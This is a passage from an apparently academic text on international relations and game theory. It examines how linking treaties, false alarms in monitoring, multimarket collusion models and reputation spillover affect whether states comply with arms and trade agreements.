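At q = 0.5 with no false alarms, the arms limit in the running example holds because the state gains 10 from a breach and expects to lose 12. With f = 0.05, the expected loss falls to 9 and the limit fails. False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. First, a compliant state also risks punishment, so a breach raises that risk by 45 percentage points instead of 50. Second, cooperation is likely to end sooner, after 20 years on average, which reduces the value of the bundle from 30 to 25 even if nobody cheats. If each state's monitoring of the other is prone to the same errors, the expected loss falls further, to about 7.4. The looser arms limit described earlier, with g = 5 and ℓ = 1.5, would still survive a 5 percent rate of false alarms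 about one side, because the expected loss would be 8.25.

Forgiving an apparent breach is dangerous even when it is probably a false alarm, as economists learned from cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that try to keep prices high without being able to see what their rivals do. A low price may mean that a rival has secretly sold more than its share, or only that demand is weak. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above some threshold, compete for several periods when it falls below, and then return to cooperation. Weak demand can therefore set off a price war even though, in equilibrium, no firm cheats and all of them know it. If the firms forgave low prices for that reason, cheating would become profitable.

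The cost of punishing the innocent has a simple lower bound. Suppose that a punishment costs the punished state W in present value. A breach raises the chance of punishment by q−f, so deterrence requires (q−f)W ≥ g. A state that always complies still suffers the punishment with probability f each year, which costs it at least

gf/(q−f)

a year on average. For the arms limit with q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, this is 1.1 a year, about half of what the limit is worth to each state. If q = 0.85 and f = 0.15, the cost rises to 2.1, slightly more than the limit's whole value of 2. The states could still deter a breach by linking the limit to trade, since the violator would gain 10 and expect to lose 10.5, but they would do better to give up the arms limit and keep the trade agreement safe from its alarms.

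When detection is good, states can lose less by suspending cooperation temporarily than by ending it for good. With q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a four-year suspension is enough to deter a breach, and the bundle is then worth 26.8 to each state, compared with 25 if every alarm ended it permanently. A temporary suspension deters less than permanent punishment, so it cannot sustain an arms limit that fails even under the permanent threat.

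States could also punish only when two independent sources both report a breach, but this helps least when breaches are hardest to see. With q = 0.9 and f = 0.05 for each source, false alarms become very rare, and the expected loss from a breach rises from 17 to 19. With q = 0.5, the expected loss falls from 9 to less than 6, because both sources catch the same breach only a quarter of the time.

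### How linkage spreads false alarms

A false alarm about weapons would ordinarily damage only the arms limit. With linked punishment it ends trade as well. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, a working paper from the United States Federal Trade Commission, illustrates the danger with two firms that meet in two markets. Demand fails in each market with probability 1/4, and the firms cannot tell weak demand from secret price cutting, so they stop colluding when either occurs. After one period, the possible outcomes have the following probabilities:

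| | Cooperation in both markets | In one | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate punishment | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Linked punishment | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

Linking removes the outcome in which cooperation collapses in one market and survives in the other. The average number of markets in which the firms still cooperate falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. Thomas and Willig (2006) later named this danger in the title of their article, *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact*.

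Thomas considers this example too simple to settle the matter, because firms would choose a more careful rule. He therefore looked for the most profitable symmetric arrangement the firms could sustain. His method works with the payoffs after each outcome and does not require a list of possible strategies. In each market, a firm that earns nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it or there were no customers.

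He first linked a market with certain demand to one with uncertain demand, which resembles linking a trade agreement to an arms limit. If the firms can already collude in each market separately, linking adds nothing, even though they could threaten more punishment in the certain market than collusion there requires. The firms would like to forgive a bad result in the uncertain market and punish harshly only if both markets went badly. But a firm could then cheat in the uncertain market alone and never face the harsh punishment, because the certain market goes badly only if someone cheats in it.

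If the firms cannot collude in the uncertain market alone, linking the two markets may make it possible. After a bad result in the uncertain market, they reduce profits in the certain one, much as states would suspend trade after an alarm about weapons. In Thomas's model, this is worthwhile only if demand fails at most half the time. Above that rate, the firms lose more in the certain market than they gain in the uncertain one, even when the pooled condition suggests that they could collude in both.

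Some uncertainty in both markets can make linking useful. In one of Thomas's examples, δ is 0.75 and demand fails with probability 0.4 in market A and 0.1 in market B. If the firms treat the markets separately, they cannot collude in A, and each earns 1.6 times one period's monopoly profit in B, measured in present value. Linked punishment raises each firm's total to 2.2 times one period's monopoly profit. The firms carry on as usual after a bad result in B alone, impose a small penalty after one in A alone, and end nearly all cooperation after bad results in both. A firm that cheats in B therefore faces a 40 percent chance that A will also go badly and nearly all cooperation will end. The firms would still do better with less noise in A. If demand failed there with probability 0.2, linking would add nothing, but each firm could earn 2.8 times one period's monopoly profit without it.

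Thomas also found that linking does not help when both markets have very little noise. The firms again want to be lenient after one bad result and severe after two. But a firm can then cheat in one market and blame its rival's losses on bad luck, because the other market is very unlikely to go badly too. The firms cannot fix this by making the severe punishment worse, because the harshest punishment available is to end all cooperation. A government could exploit a lenient rule in the same way by violating one well-monitored treaty.

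### Judging many alarms together

The firms in Thomas's two markets have very little evidence to combine, but two states with ten agreements would have more. Suppose the agreements are identical, each with g = 2 and ℓ = 1, and that δ = 0.8. Each agreement independently produces an alarm with probability 0.5 after a breach and 0.05 otherwise. For simplicity, only one of the states is under suspicion.

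If a single alarm ends all ten agreements, the partner wrongly punishes a compliant state in 40 percent of years. If the partner waits for three or more alarms in the same year, this happens in only about 1 percent of years, and the partner still catches a state that cheats on all ten about 95 percent of the time. But a state that cheats on only one is punished about 4 percent of the time. The following table compares the expected losses under different rules.

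| Rule | Chance of false punishment in a year | Expected loss from cheating on one (gain 2) | Expected loss from cheating on all ten (gain 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alarm ends only its own agreement | 5% for each agreement | 1.5 | 15 |
| One alarm ends all ten | 40% | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Two alarms end all ten | 9% | 4.0 | 26.9 |
| Three alarms end all ten | 1% | 1.1 | 35.7 |

Only the two-alarm rule deters a state from breaking one agreement, all ten, or any number in between. If one alarm triggers punishment, the state expects cooperation to collapse soon anyway, so it may as well break every agreement while it can. If punishment takes three alarms, a single hidden breach carries too little risk to be deterred. Under the two-alarm rule, false alarms reduce the value of the ten agreements to each state from 50 to about 37, but punishing breaches of each agreement separately would sustain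 none of them.

When breaches are visible, linking identical agreements doesn't save them if each would fail on its own. Here, each agreement fails on its own because its alarms are unreliable, but the states can learn more from ten alarms than from one. Thomas reports that Gertner and McCutcheon reached a corresponding result for firms in 1994. They found that when demand shocks are hidden, firms operating in several identical markets benefit from making their decisions for all the markets together.

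With more agreements, the states can deter a single breach without frequent false punishment. Suppose there are 100 such agreements and the partner punishes after eleven or more alarms. The rule again punishes a state that has not cheated in about 1 percent of years. One breach is only a quarter as likely to push the count over the threshold as it was under the rule of three alarms out of ten. But the state now stands to lose ten times as much, so its expected loss from one breach rises from 1.1 to 2.7, which is more than the gain of 2. Cheating on all 100 would almost certainly trigger punishment.

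Matsushima (1998), in *Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion*, proved that firms that meet in only one market and cannot perfectly monitor each other cannot achieve the best joint outcome in a self-enforcing way. If they meet in enough distinct markets, they can come close to it, and they need only slightly more patience than they would with perfect monitoring. Uncertainty about individual breaches then barely reduces their profit per market. The result does not extend to agreements that would all fail even if every breach were visible.

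Kobayashi and Ohta (2012), in *Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact*, studied two firms that both see the same good or bad signal in each market. In the best arrangement that treats the firms symmetrically and involves no random choices, the total efficiency loss is no greater than it would be in the single market where cheating is most tempting. With separate punishment for each of the ten agreements above, a compliant state would have to lose at least gf/(q−f) = 0.22 a year per agreement, or 2.2 in all. Pooled punishment could reduce that total to as little as 0.22.

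One way to reach this lower loss is to punish only if all ten agreements give an alarm at once. A breach of one agreement makes an alarm on that agreement ten times as likely, and so makes ten simultaneous alarms ten times as likely too. But simultaneous alarms are so rare that the threat would deter only a state that cared enormously about the future. δ would have to be at least 0.98 with two agreements, and within five trillionths of 1 with ten. Sekiguchi (2015), in *Multimarket contact under demand fluctuations*, notes that Kobayashi and Ohta cover any number of markets but assume sufficiently patient firms, while Matsushima allows for impatience but considers what happens as the number of markets grows without limit.

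### Many agreements with changing temptations

Linking many agreements also helps when temptation varies from year to year, even if every breach is visible. Suppose that at δ = 0.8 a fishing agreement has a stake of ℓ = 2, so a violator would lose 8. The gain from breach is usually 3, but in one year out of ten, when fish are unusually plentiful, it is 30. A single agreement therefore cannot hold every year. If two states have many such agreements and the good seasons are independent, the gain from breaching all of them is usually close to 5.7 per agreement, which is less than the 8 per agreement that a violator would lose if they were linked.

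Li and Powell (2018), in *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations*, proved that this average is what matters when the relationship is broad enough. In their model, the parties keep every agreement except in the rare years when the average temptation is too high. In those years they suspend cooperation by mutual consent, and nobody treats this as a breach. Such years become vanishingly rare as the number of agreements grows.

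Sekiguchi obtained a stronger result for firms that compete on price. If the firms are patient enough, their total profit across all markets, not only their profit per market, approaches the profit from full collusion. Li and Powell's result would still allow the total shortfall to grow with the square root of the number of markets. For example, the shortfall could be 10 across 100 markets that would each yield 1 under full collusion.

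Both results assume that the parties can see one another's past actions, so they do not show that having many agreements can make up for poor monitoring. Li and Powell extend their approach to contracts between an employer and workers whose performance the employer can measure only with error. That case is closer to an arms limit, but employers can pay bonuses after a good result, whereas states seldom reward each other for a year without a suspected breach.

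### When the two sides see different evidence

The rules for counting alarms assume that both states know how many there have been, but governments usually keep their intelligence secret. Suppose an informer tells one state about a hidden laboratory, and that state responds by suspending trade. If the other state has no laboratory, it sees an unprovoked breach of the trade agreement and may retaliate. Even a guilty state may not know whether its partner has found the laboratory or is cheating on trade. Game theorists call it private monitoring when each side receives signals that the other cannot see.

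*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) studies cooperation among parties who observe different things. Secret price cutting is a standard example. A firm sees its own sales fall, but its rival does not see those sales and cannot tell what the firm will infer from them. Each firm then has to guess what the other has seen, what the other thinks it has seen, and whether punishment has already begun.

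Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors*, avoid this guesswork with what theorists call belief-free strategies. Each player mixes cooperation and punishment at rates that leave the other with no better reply, whatever it believes about the evidence its opponent holds. For a single market, they take as their benchmark a variant of tit-for-tat by Ely and Välimäki. A player who sees a bad signal punishes with some probability, and one who sees a good signal during punishment forgives with some probability. If signals are right with probability p and the gain from breach is x times the value of cooperation, each player obtains

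1 − (1−p)x/(2p−1)

of the value of full cooperation. The shortfall is the same cost gf/(q−f) as before, with f = 1−p and q = p. When signals are right 90 percent of the time and x = 0.5, the players keep about 94 percent of the value.

Iwasaki and colleagues then construct a strategy for several markets at once. A player divides the markets into two groups and, when punishing, stops cooperating in only one, leaving the other protected. The player reacts strongly if every market in the protected group gives a bad signal. Otherwise, the chance of punishment rises slightly with each bad signal in the other group, so even a single breach carries some risk. With enough markets, the strategy achieves more per market than the benchmark, and it requires only moderate patience. Iwasaki and colleagues contrast it with a general theorem on private monitoring whose strategies are extremely complicated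 and need nearly complete patience.

This construction does not cover the running example. In the version for two markets, no amount of patience or accuracy is enough if the gain from breach is at least as large as the value of cooperation. Both agreements fail this test, with x = 5 for the arms limit and x = 1.5 for the trade agreement. The strategy also requires each government to randomize its response to a suspicion, using precisely calculated probabilities. A cabinet seems unlikely to suspend an arms treaty on the result of a lottery, and its rival seems even less likely to be able to check that the lottery was fair.

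Cooperation can also be harder to sustain in large treaties, where one member's conduct may barely affect what the others observe. *Folk theorems* in game theory show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold it to, even with many kinds of noisy signals. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that this fails if signals are differentially private, meaning that one player's conduct barely changes the probability of any signal. Play in every period must then be close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with strong temptations to defect. A treaty on greenhouse gases would come close to this case if its members could measure only the total concentration in the atmosphere, since one small country's cheating would hardly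 affect the reading. Linking the treaty to trade would not help if members could not tell whom to punish.

More information does not always help cooperation either. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, start from several cartels whose members hid their prices and sales from one another. They show that this secrecy can sometimes help cartels sustain higher profits, because a firm that knows more about its rivals can find more profitable ways to cheat. Likewise, a state that learns exactly when its partner's satellites pass overhead can move its weapons between passes. States therefore have to distinguish information about compliance, which helps deter breaches, from information about monitoring, which may help a violator.

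Governments also do not know exactly how much their partners care about the future. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain in equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold, so players need not know one another's exact patience. The strategies with finely adjusted probabilities may not meet this standard, because probabilities that make a player indifferent at one discount factor generally fail to do so at another.

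### Whether treaties meet the assumptions

The results on pooled alarms hold only if states have many agreements of comparable importance. Two neighbouring states might have dozens of routine agreements on fishing, customs and air traffic, but probably not dozens of arms limits. If one agreement offers a much larger temptation than the rest, counting alarms across all of them does little to protect it. Suppose that one of the ten agreements above had g = 10 instead of 2. Cheating on it alone would bring an expected loss of 4.0 under the rule of two alarms and 4.4 under the rule of one. Both are below 10, so a state would cheat under either rule. The states would need to give alarms from that agreement more weight than alarms from the others, and enforcement would again depend on how well they could monitor it.

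The least realistic assumption may be that errors are independent across agreements. A government often relies on one intelligence service for evidence about several treaties, and a bad source or a hostile mood in the capital can make innocent activity look suspicious under all of them. In the extreme case, all ten agreements produce false alarms together in 5 percent of years, and none do in other years. The three-alarm rule then leads to wrongful punishment in 5 percent of years instead of 1 percent, and requiring more alarms does not help. Missed breaches can also be correlated. If a state that cheats on all ten agreements is equally likely to hide every violation or none, its partner catches it half the time instead of 95 percent of the time. States could reduce this problem by using separate sources for separate treaties, such as fisheries patrols, customs records and satellite images,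 and asking different analysts to judge them.

These models treat the probabilities q and f as fixed and known. A real violator can lower q by spending money to hide a breach, and it has the most reason to do so where a secret breach would be most valuable. A government that wants an excuse to leave a treaty can treat weak evidence as an alarm, which raises f for its partner. Both sides may also find it hard to learn these probabilities from experience, because a state may deny a breach whether it is guilty or innocent.

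Waiting for several alarms also creates a political problem. The two-alarm rule works partly because the government ignores a single report of a violation, even a credible one, but opposition parties and allies would probably demand a response. If the government gives in and ends every agreement, it is back to the rule that misfires in 40 percent of years. If it suspends only the agreement in question, it loses the advantage of linking that agreement to the others.

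## Whether a breach in one field changes trust in another

A breach of the arms limit can damage trade even without linked punishment, if trading partners conclude that a state that cheats on weapons will probably cheat them too. Their conclusion depends on what they think the breach revealed about the state.

### A guess about a hidden trait

A reputation is a belief about a trait that others cannot observe directly, such as how patient a government is, how well it controls its own agencies, or how much its leaders mind breaking their word. Other states infer the trait from past conduct and use it to predict future conduct. A breach in one field therefore changes trust in another, an effect called spillover, only if observers think the same trait governs conduct in both.

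Suppose a partner thinks a state has a 70 percent chance of being reliable in arms control. A reliable state breaches in 5 percent of years, because of accidents and emergencies, and an unreliable one in 50 percent. Out of 1,000 such states, 700 would be reliable and 300 unreliable. In a given year, 35 of the reliable states and 150 of the unreliable ones would breach. Only 35 of the 185 states that breach are reliable, so one observed breach cuts the partner's trust from 70 to 19 percent.

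Suppose the partner also had 70 percent trust in the state's trade promises. That trust falls to 19 percent as well if the same trait governs both fields, and stays at 70 percent if separate traits do. If the partner puts the chance of a shared trait at one in five, its trust falls to 0.2 × 19 + 0.8 × 70, or about 60 percent.

A drop of this size could be enough to deter a breach of the arms limit in the running example. A state that breaks the limit gains 10 and loses 8 (at a discount factor of δ = 0.8), so a further loss of 2 would deter it. If trade shrank in proportion to trust, the state would lose about 0.6 a year of the 4 that trade is worth to it, or 2.3 in total. But this overestimates the loss by treating it as permanent. After one more year of honest trade, trust would be back to 74 percent, compared with 82 percent if the breach had never happened. The partner might also trade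 as before as long as it thought the state was more likely than not to be reliable.

### Why lenders need spillover

Loans to governments are a well-studied case because courts can rarely force a government to repay. Wanting to borrow again gives governments a reason to repay, but Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989) that this motive alone cannot support lending if a government that defaults can still save abroad.

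Suppose lenders never let a country owe more than 100, at 5 percent interest. The country waits until it owes 100 and then defaults. Nobody will lend to it again, but foreign banks still accept its deposits and pay the same 5 percent. Each year it deposits what it would have paid its lenders, minus 5. In a bad year, it instead withdraws what it would have borrowed, plus 5. Its balance always equals 100 minus the debt it would otherwise have had. Since that debt would never have exceeded 100, the balance never falls below zero, and the country has 5 more to spend every year than if it hadn't defaulted.

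Lenders who foresee this will not let the debt reach 100. But the same reasoning applies to any lower ceiling, so they will not lend at all. Bulow and Rogoff extended the argument to countries with uncertain incomes by assuming that a defaulter can buy insurance abroad if it pays in advance. They concluded that small countries can borrow only if creditors can impose direct sanctions, such as interfering with a defaulter's trade.

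Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe replied in *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1998) that this argument assumes a partial reputation, in which default affects only what lenders think. In their model, a government also needs others to trust it in a second relationship, and they don't know whether it is the honest type that always keeps its word. Default reveals that it isn't, which damages the second relationship too. A bank deposit can replace future loans but not this lost trust. In the example above, the country would repay if default ended a relationship worth more than 5 a year. If default had only a one-in-five chance of ending it, the relationship would have to be worth more than 25 a year.

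Cole and Kehoe's reply is valid, but it depends on the assumption that a breach in one field changes trust in another. Governments do sometimes repay when creditors have little legal power over them. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, mention American states that agreed to repay foreign creditors in the 1840s even though the creditors could not sue in federal court. The economist William English attributed this to concern for reputation, but the states may have been concerned only about their future access to credit.

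### The case for a general reputation

Robert Keohane, a political scientist, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments keep to international rules against their short-run interests partly because a damaged reputation makes later agreements harder to reach. Guzman's theory of compliance rests on the same idea. For reputation to support compliance widely, four things have to be true:

- Other states learn of the breach and hold the violator responsible.
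- They conclude that it is less reliable in other fields too.
- They offer it worse terms as a result, or none.
- The leaders who decide whether to breach care about this loss.

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) uses a simple model in which observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply if doing so means giving up no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount Y. Both amounts exclude any effect on the state's reputation. Observers revise their beliefs only when a state does something they did not expect.

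Suppose X is 5 and Y is 1. A state that complies with the arms limit gives up 2, because it would gain 10 from a breach and lose 8. Observers expect a good state to comply and a bad one to breach, so they learn something about the state from either choice. They learn nothing when a state keeps the trade agreement, because breaking it would leave the state worse off whatever its reputation. In Guzman's example, Iceland would not improve its reputation by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Observers also learn nothing from a breach that everyone expected, as when a civil war keeps officials from enforcing an environmental treaty.

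The model assumes that observers know how much a state gives up by complying. That may be roughly true of a tariff, since exporters and their lobbyists argue about it in public. But a rival can rarely tell how much a government thinks it would gain from a secret weapon, so it cannot easily judge how much restraint a year of compliance required.

### Why the damage may stay in one field

Downs and Jones point out that the same state often complies much better with some treaties than with others. If each state had a single reputation, it should keep all its treaties about equally well. Other governments have good reason to consider these differences. They know, for example, that the United States has fallen behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and officials in each organization plan around the US record with their own organization.

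Downs and Jones attribute the variation to fluctuations in the burden of compliance. A recession may make it hard for a state to repay its loans but have little effect on whether it obeys a pesticide treaty. A treaty on trade in endangered species is much harder to police for the United States, with its heavy border traffic, than for Switzerland. They conclude that a breach gives observers reason to revise their beliefs only about agreements that are subject to the same or similar sources of fluctuation and that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

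The condition on costs plays the same role as the shared trait in the belief-updating example. How much a breach matters also depends on how well observers already know the state. Downs and Jones imagine hiring a teenager who turns out to be bad at building websites. If he has just moved in next door, you may decide not to let him look after your house either, but if he has worked for you reliably for years, you conclude only that he can't program.

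The updating example gives the same result. The table shows trust in a state's trade promises before and after it breaches an arms agreement, first for a state with no record and then for one that has visibly kept its trade promises for five years.

| Chance that the trait is shared | No record in trade | Five years of compliance in trade |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 70% → 19% | 98% → 85% |
| One in two | 70% → 44% | 98% → 95% |
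| One in five | 70% → 60% | 98% → 97% |
| None | 70% → 70% | 98% → 98% |

Spillover should therefore matter most for new states and new regimes. Downs and Jones expect these to take particular care over their early agreements, but think the effect on overall compliance is modest, because few states are new at any time and most soon build up separate records in different fields.

The condition on value follows from an argument about patience. In the running example, a state needs a discount factor of at least 0.83 to keep the arms limit and at least 0.60 to keep the trade agreement. Suppose observers think the state's discount factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. They then give it an 80 percent chance of keeping the trade agreement. If it breaks the arms limit, they learn that its discount factor is below 0.83, and they lower that chance to 70 percent. If it breaks the trade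 agreement instead, they know it would break the arms limit too.

Breaking a less valuable agreement is therefore weak evidence about a more valuable one. In an example from Downs and Jones, a small Haitian force turned American troops away from Port-au-Prince. An American official reportedly called this a blow to American credibility, but German officials had no reason to doubt that the United States would defend Germany, a commitment it obviously valued far more. A small ally with no greater claim on American help than Haiti had more reason to worry. If patience is the hidden trait, breaking the less valuable agreement still lowers trust in the more valuable one slightly, since trust in the trade agreement fell by 10 points.

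States sometimes cut trade over a breach in another field, as with the sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections. But Downs and Jones regard those sanctions as coercion, because the states imposing them did not expect Iraq to become less reliable in trade. They suggest telling lost trust from coercion by whether a state reduces cooperation where another breach would hurt it most or where the reduction would most hurt the violator.

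Guzman had two replies to the idea of separate reputations. In his 2006 essay, he argued that they can strengthen compliance in the fields a state cares about, because each trade decision counts for more if only conduct in trade affects a state's reputation in trade. This is a good defence of trade law, but it does not help the arms limit, because a state that breaks the limit would keep its good name in trade. His other reply was that complete separation is implausible. In his later book, he compared a breach to a stone dropped in a lake, with ripples that weaken as they spread, and argued that a violator reveals that it cares less about the future in general. The fall from 80 to 70 percent is an example of this weaker effect. Guzman thus disagrees with Downs and Jones mainly about how large the effect is, which only evidence can settle.

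### Leaders with little time left

A damaged reputation may hurt a state for decades, but the government that decides whether to breach will usually leave office before the harm ends. Brewster (2009) argues in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that Guzman overstates the effect of reputation by treating the state as a single, very long-lived person. Suppose that breaching the arms limit would end both the limit and the trade agreement, which together are worth 6 a year to the state. At δ = 0.8, the state would lose 24. But a leader who expects to leave office in two years and ignores everything after that counts a loss of only 8.6, which is less than the gain of 10 from the breach.

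Political parties last longer than leaders, but they also have to win the next election, so Brewster doubts that they solve the problem of short-term thinking. Dictators do not always take a longer view either. One who feels secure may care about the state's reputation decades from now, but one facing a revolt may care only about the next few months.

Observers can also see when a government changes. Brewster considers the damage the Bush administration did to the United States' reputation by holding detainees at Guantanamo Bay. If other governments blamed the administration's own views, a new president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the power that the constitution gives every president in wartime, repair might take a constitutional change. A reputation that belongs to the state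 rather than the government gives a leader little reason to comply, because nothing the leader does will change it much.

Depending on leaders' policies, a breach in one field can increase trust in another. Brewster imagines a Green Party winning an election and breaking a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules. Other governments may then trust the country less on trade but more on environmental treaties. In the updating example, the same trait would make a state less reliable in one field and more reliable in the other.

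Brewster also doubts that other states would act on a violator's bad reputation when they all need it to take part. Shutting a country out of climate treaties because it missed its Kyoto targets would leave the atmosphere worse off. The same problem applies to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Reputation can support such agreements only if the violator loses something in another field, so the case for reputation as enforcement depends even more on spillover.

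Guzman had already conceded that reputation is only one influence among many, and in 2006 he left open whether it attaches to issues, to governments or to pairs of countries. In his view, short time horizons weaken the influence of reputation but do not remove it. Brewster objects that a theory this flexible can explain any outcome. One could use Guzman's theory to argue that the United States did either great or little damage to its reputation when it broke trade law by raising steel tariffs in 2002. To make the theory testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which other fields a given breach should affect, and by how much.

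### Breaches that nobody sees

A partner can revise its beliefs only in response to what it observes, so a hidden breach does not damage a state's reputation, which may even improve. Suppose the partner has a 10 percent chance of noticing a breach in the year it happens, so that it catches an unreliable state in 5 percent of years and a reliable one in 0.5 percent. After ten years without noticing a breach, its confidence that the state is reliable rises from 70 to 79 percent, even if the state cheated in half of those years.

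False alarms weaken the evidence further. If an alarm follows half of all breaches but also occurs in 5 percent of years of compliance, a single alarm reduces trust from 70 percent to 38 percent, compared with 19 percent if there were no false alarms. With a one-in-five chance that the trait is shared across fields, trust in other fields falls only to 64 percent.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson studied how long a reputation can last when others see only noisy signals of a player's conduct. The player is either committed, meaning that it always behaves in the same way, or strategic, meaning that it acts in its own interest. They proved that if the player is strategic, the others will eventually become almost certain of this. The result holds only if the signals carry some information about the player's conduct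 and the reputation is for behaviour that the player could not sustain in equilibrium if everyone knew it was strategic.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the others went on thinking the player might be committed. They would have to expect a strategic player to behave the same way, since otherwise they could eventually tell the two apart from the signals. But then they would dismiss a bad signal as noise, and a strategic player could cheat with almost no loss of trust. Once it cheated, its signals would differ from those of a committed player, and the others would gradually learn that it was not committed. The temptation to cheat can be strong. In the updating example, an alarm lowers a partner's trust in a state only from 99 percent to 96 percent.

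A reputation for honesty therefore cannot support the arms limit forever if each state would break the limit once its partner knew it complied only out of self-interest. But two states can sustain the trade agreement even when both are known to act this way. How long a reputation lasts depends on how quickly others learn, which could take decades if monitoring is poor. By then, a state might have enjoyed most of the benefits of a false reputation. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson suggest that lasting reputations need some source of new uncertainty about the player. Elections could be such a source, so the changes of government that weaken reputational penalties in Brewster's account may also make reputations last.

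### What accused states do about it

When others notice a breach, they have to decide what it means, and the accused state will try to influence their judgment. Morse and Pratt (2019), in *Compliance and Contestation*, divide this effort into two stages. The state first tries to avoid blame. It may claim to be a victim of unfair rules or biased monitors, or call the breach an accident. If others still hold it responsible, it tries to convince them that the breach will not happen again, either by playing it down or by apologizing and promising to do better.

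Their examples include Sweden, which sent two asylum seekers to Egypt in 2001, where the authorities repeatedly tortured them. A United Nations committee found that Sweden had broken its treaty obligations. Sweden largely accepted the findings but put most of the blame on Egypt, which had given assurances about how it would treat the men. Kyrgyzstan, which had sent a group of asylum seekers to Uzbekistan with similar results, said that its commitments to a regional security organization had required it to do so. Russia took the victim's approach when the World Anti-Doping Agency accused it of running a state doping programme, calling the charges baseless and attacking the agency.

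Each tactic corresponds to a different number in the updating example:

- **Claiming to be a victim** suggests that the monitors often raise false alarms.
- **Pleading an accident** suggests that even a reliable state might have breached. If the partner comes to think that a reliable state would have breached 25 percent of the time in the same circumstances, instead of 5 percent, trust falls from 70 to 54 percent rather than 19.
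- **Playing down the breach** as a special case suggests that it reveals little about other agreements, which lowers the chance that the trait is shared.
- **Apologizing and recommitting** suggests that the trait itself has changed.

A guilty state can say all of these things as easily as an innocent one, so a careful partner will discount them. Morse and Pratt expect excuses to work better for states with good records. European governments that extradite people to countries where they risk torture often point to improvements in human rights there, but Russia and Morocco never do so in Morse and Pratt's cases. They also expect a state that benefits from a treaty to say its breach was an accident, because attacking the treaty's monitors would damage something the state wants to keep. Recommitment is more burdensome, so they expect it mainly when voters at home are angry.

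Leaders may care more about their own citizens' beliefs than about those of foreign governments. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, argue that leaders contest accusations to protect their domestic image for morality, performance, lawfulness and allegiance. A leader whose secret weapons programme is discovered could appeal to allegiance by presenting the programme as loyal defence of the country. This might win votes while confirming to foreign governments that the breach was deliberate.

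### Honest in trade, deceptive in security

A state that keeps every trade promise while secretly building weapons is a hard case for any theory of spillover, because a general reputation would help it cheat until someone discovered the weapons. If its partner is sure that the same trait determines whether it keeps its promises in trade and in arms control, five years of visible compliance in trade raise the partner's trust in its arms promises from 70 to 98 percent. If the partner sees only a one-in-five chance that the trait is shared, trust still rises to 76 percent. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while little is at stake and exploits it when the stakes are high.

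The partner can avoid this trap if, like Guzman's observers, it gives the state no credit for keeping a trade agreement that the state would be worse off breaking. But by the same reasoning, the partner should not expect the state to start breaking trade promises once the weapons come to light. A trade agreement with more enforcement than it needs is well suited to use as a threat in linked punishment, but it depends so little on trust that a bad reputation hardly endangers it.

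Suppose instead that a good record in trade does carry information. When the partner discovers the weapons, it also infers that the two fields probably have little in common, since a single trait would rarely produce five years of compliance in one and a breach in the other. Its estimate of the probability that the trait is shared falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent. Its trust in the state's arms promises drops to 24 percent, while its trust in trade falls only from 98 to 97 percent. If trade shrank in proportion, the state would lose about 0.15 in total, far less than the 2 needed to deter it. The spillover would be large enough to deter the state only if the partner had been certain from the start that the trait was shared, and even then it would be barely enough.

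Deception may reveal more than an ordinary breach. Downs and Jones have in mind treaties that become burdensome because of recessions or rebellions, whereas leaders who lie for years about a weapons programme reveal something about themselves. This is a good reason to think that the trait is more likely to be shared across fields, but even a one in two chance would leave trust in trade at 95 percent. The crisis that drove the state to build weapons might also strain its trade agreements, which is why Downs and Jones think that breaches in security and trade have wider implications than those in other fields.

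Breaking an arms limit is more likely to reduce trust in trade that could serve the weapons programme than in other trade. A company that sells laboratory equipment may require the buyer to promise not to use it for weapons, and a state that has hidden such a programme has the same reason to break this promise as it had to break the arms limit. A wheat exporter has no similar reason to distrust the buyer. States that want to use reputation to protect an arms limit could therefore do more by making access to sensitive technology depend on trust than by relying on trade in general.

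Security is also where other interests most easily outweigh reputation. Thompson notes that on Guzman's own account, states are likely to breach when important security interests are at stake, and that a pariah state has little reputation left to lose. Scholars usually measure reputational loss by the treaties a violator can no longer join, but *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that other states may also take a violation as a sign that the violator threatens their security. They might then cut trade with it to avoid strengthening an enemy, even though they fully expect it to pay its bills.

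## Who would carry out the punishment

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that some state would punish a breach. If a state breaks the arms limit in the running example, its partner has to end a trade agreement from which the partner itself gains 4 a year. Outsiders who join in have to give up trade of their own because of weapons that may never threaten them. Whether states will do this depends partly on how many agreements and partners they have, and on how long those will last.

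### Overlap across issues, partners and time

When two states have agreements on many issues, the victim of a breach also carries out the punishment, so other states don't need to learn of the breach. Linking the issues then helps mainly when the agreements differ, when the two states' temptations to cheat differ, or when one issue changes the value of another.

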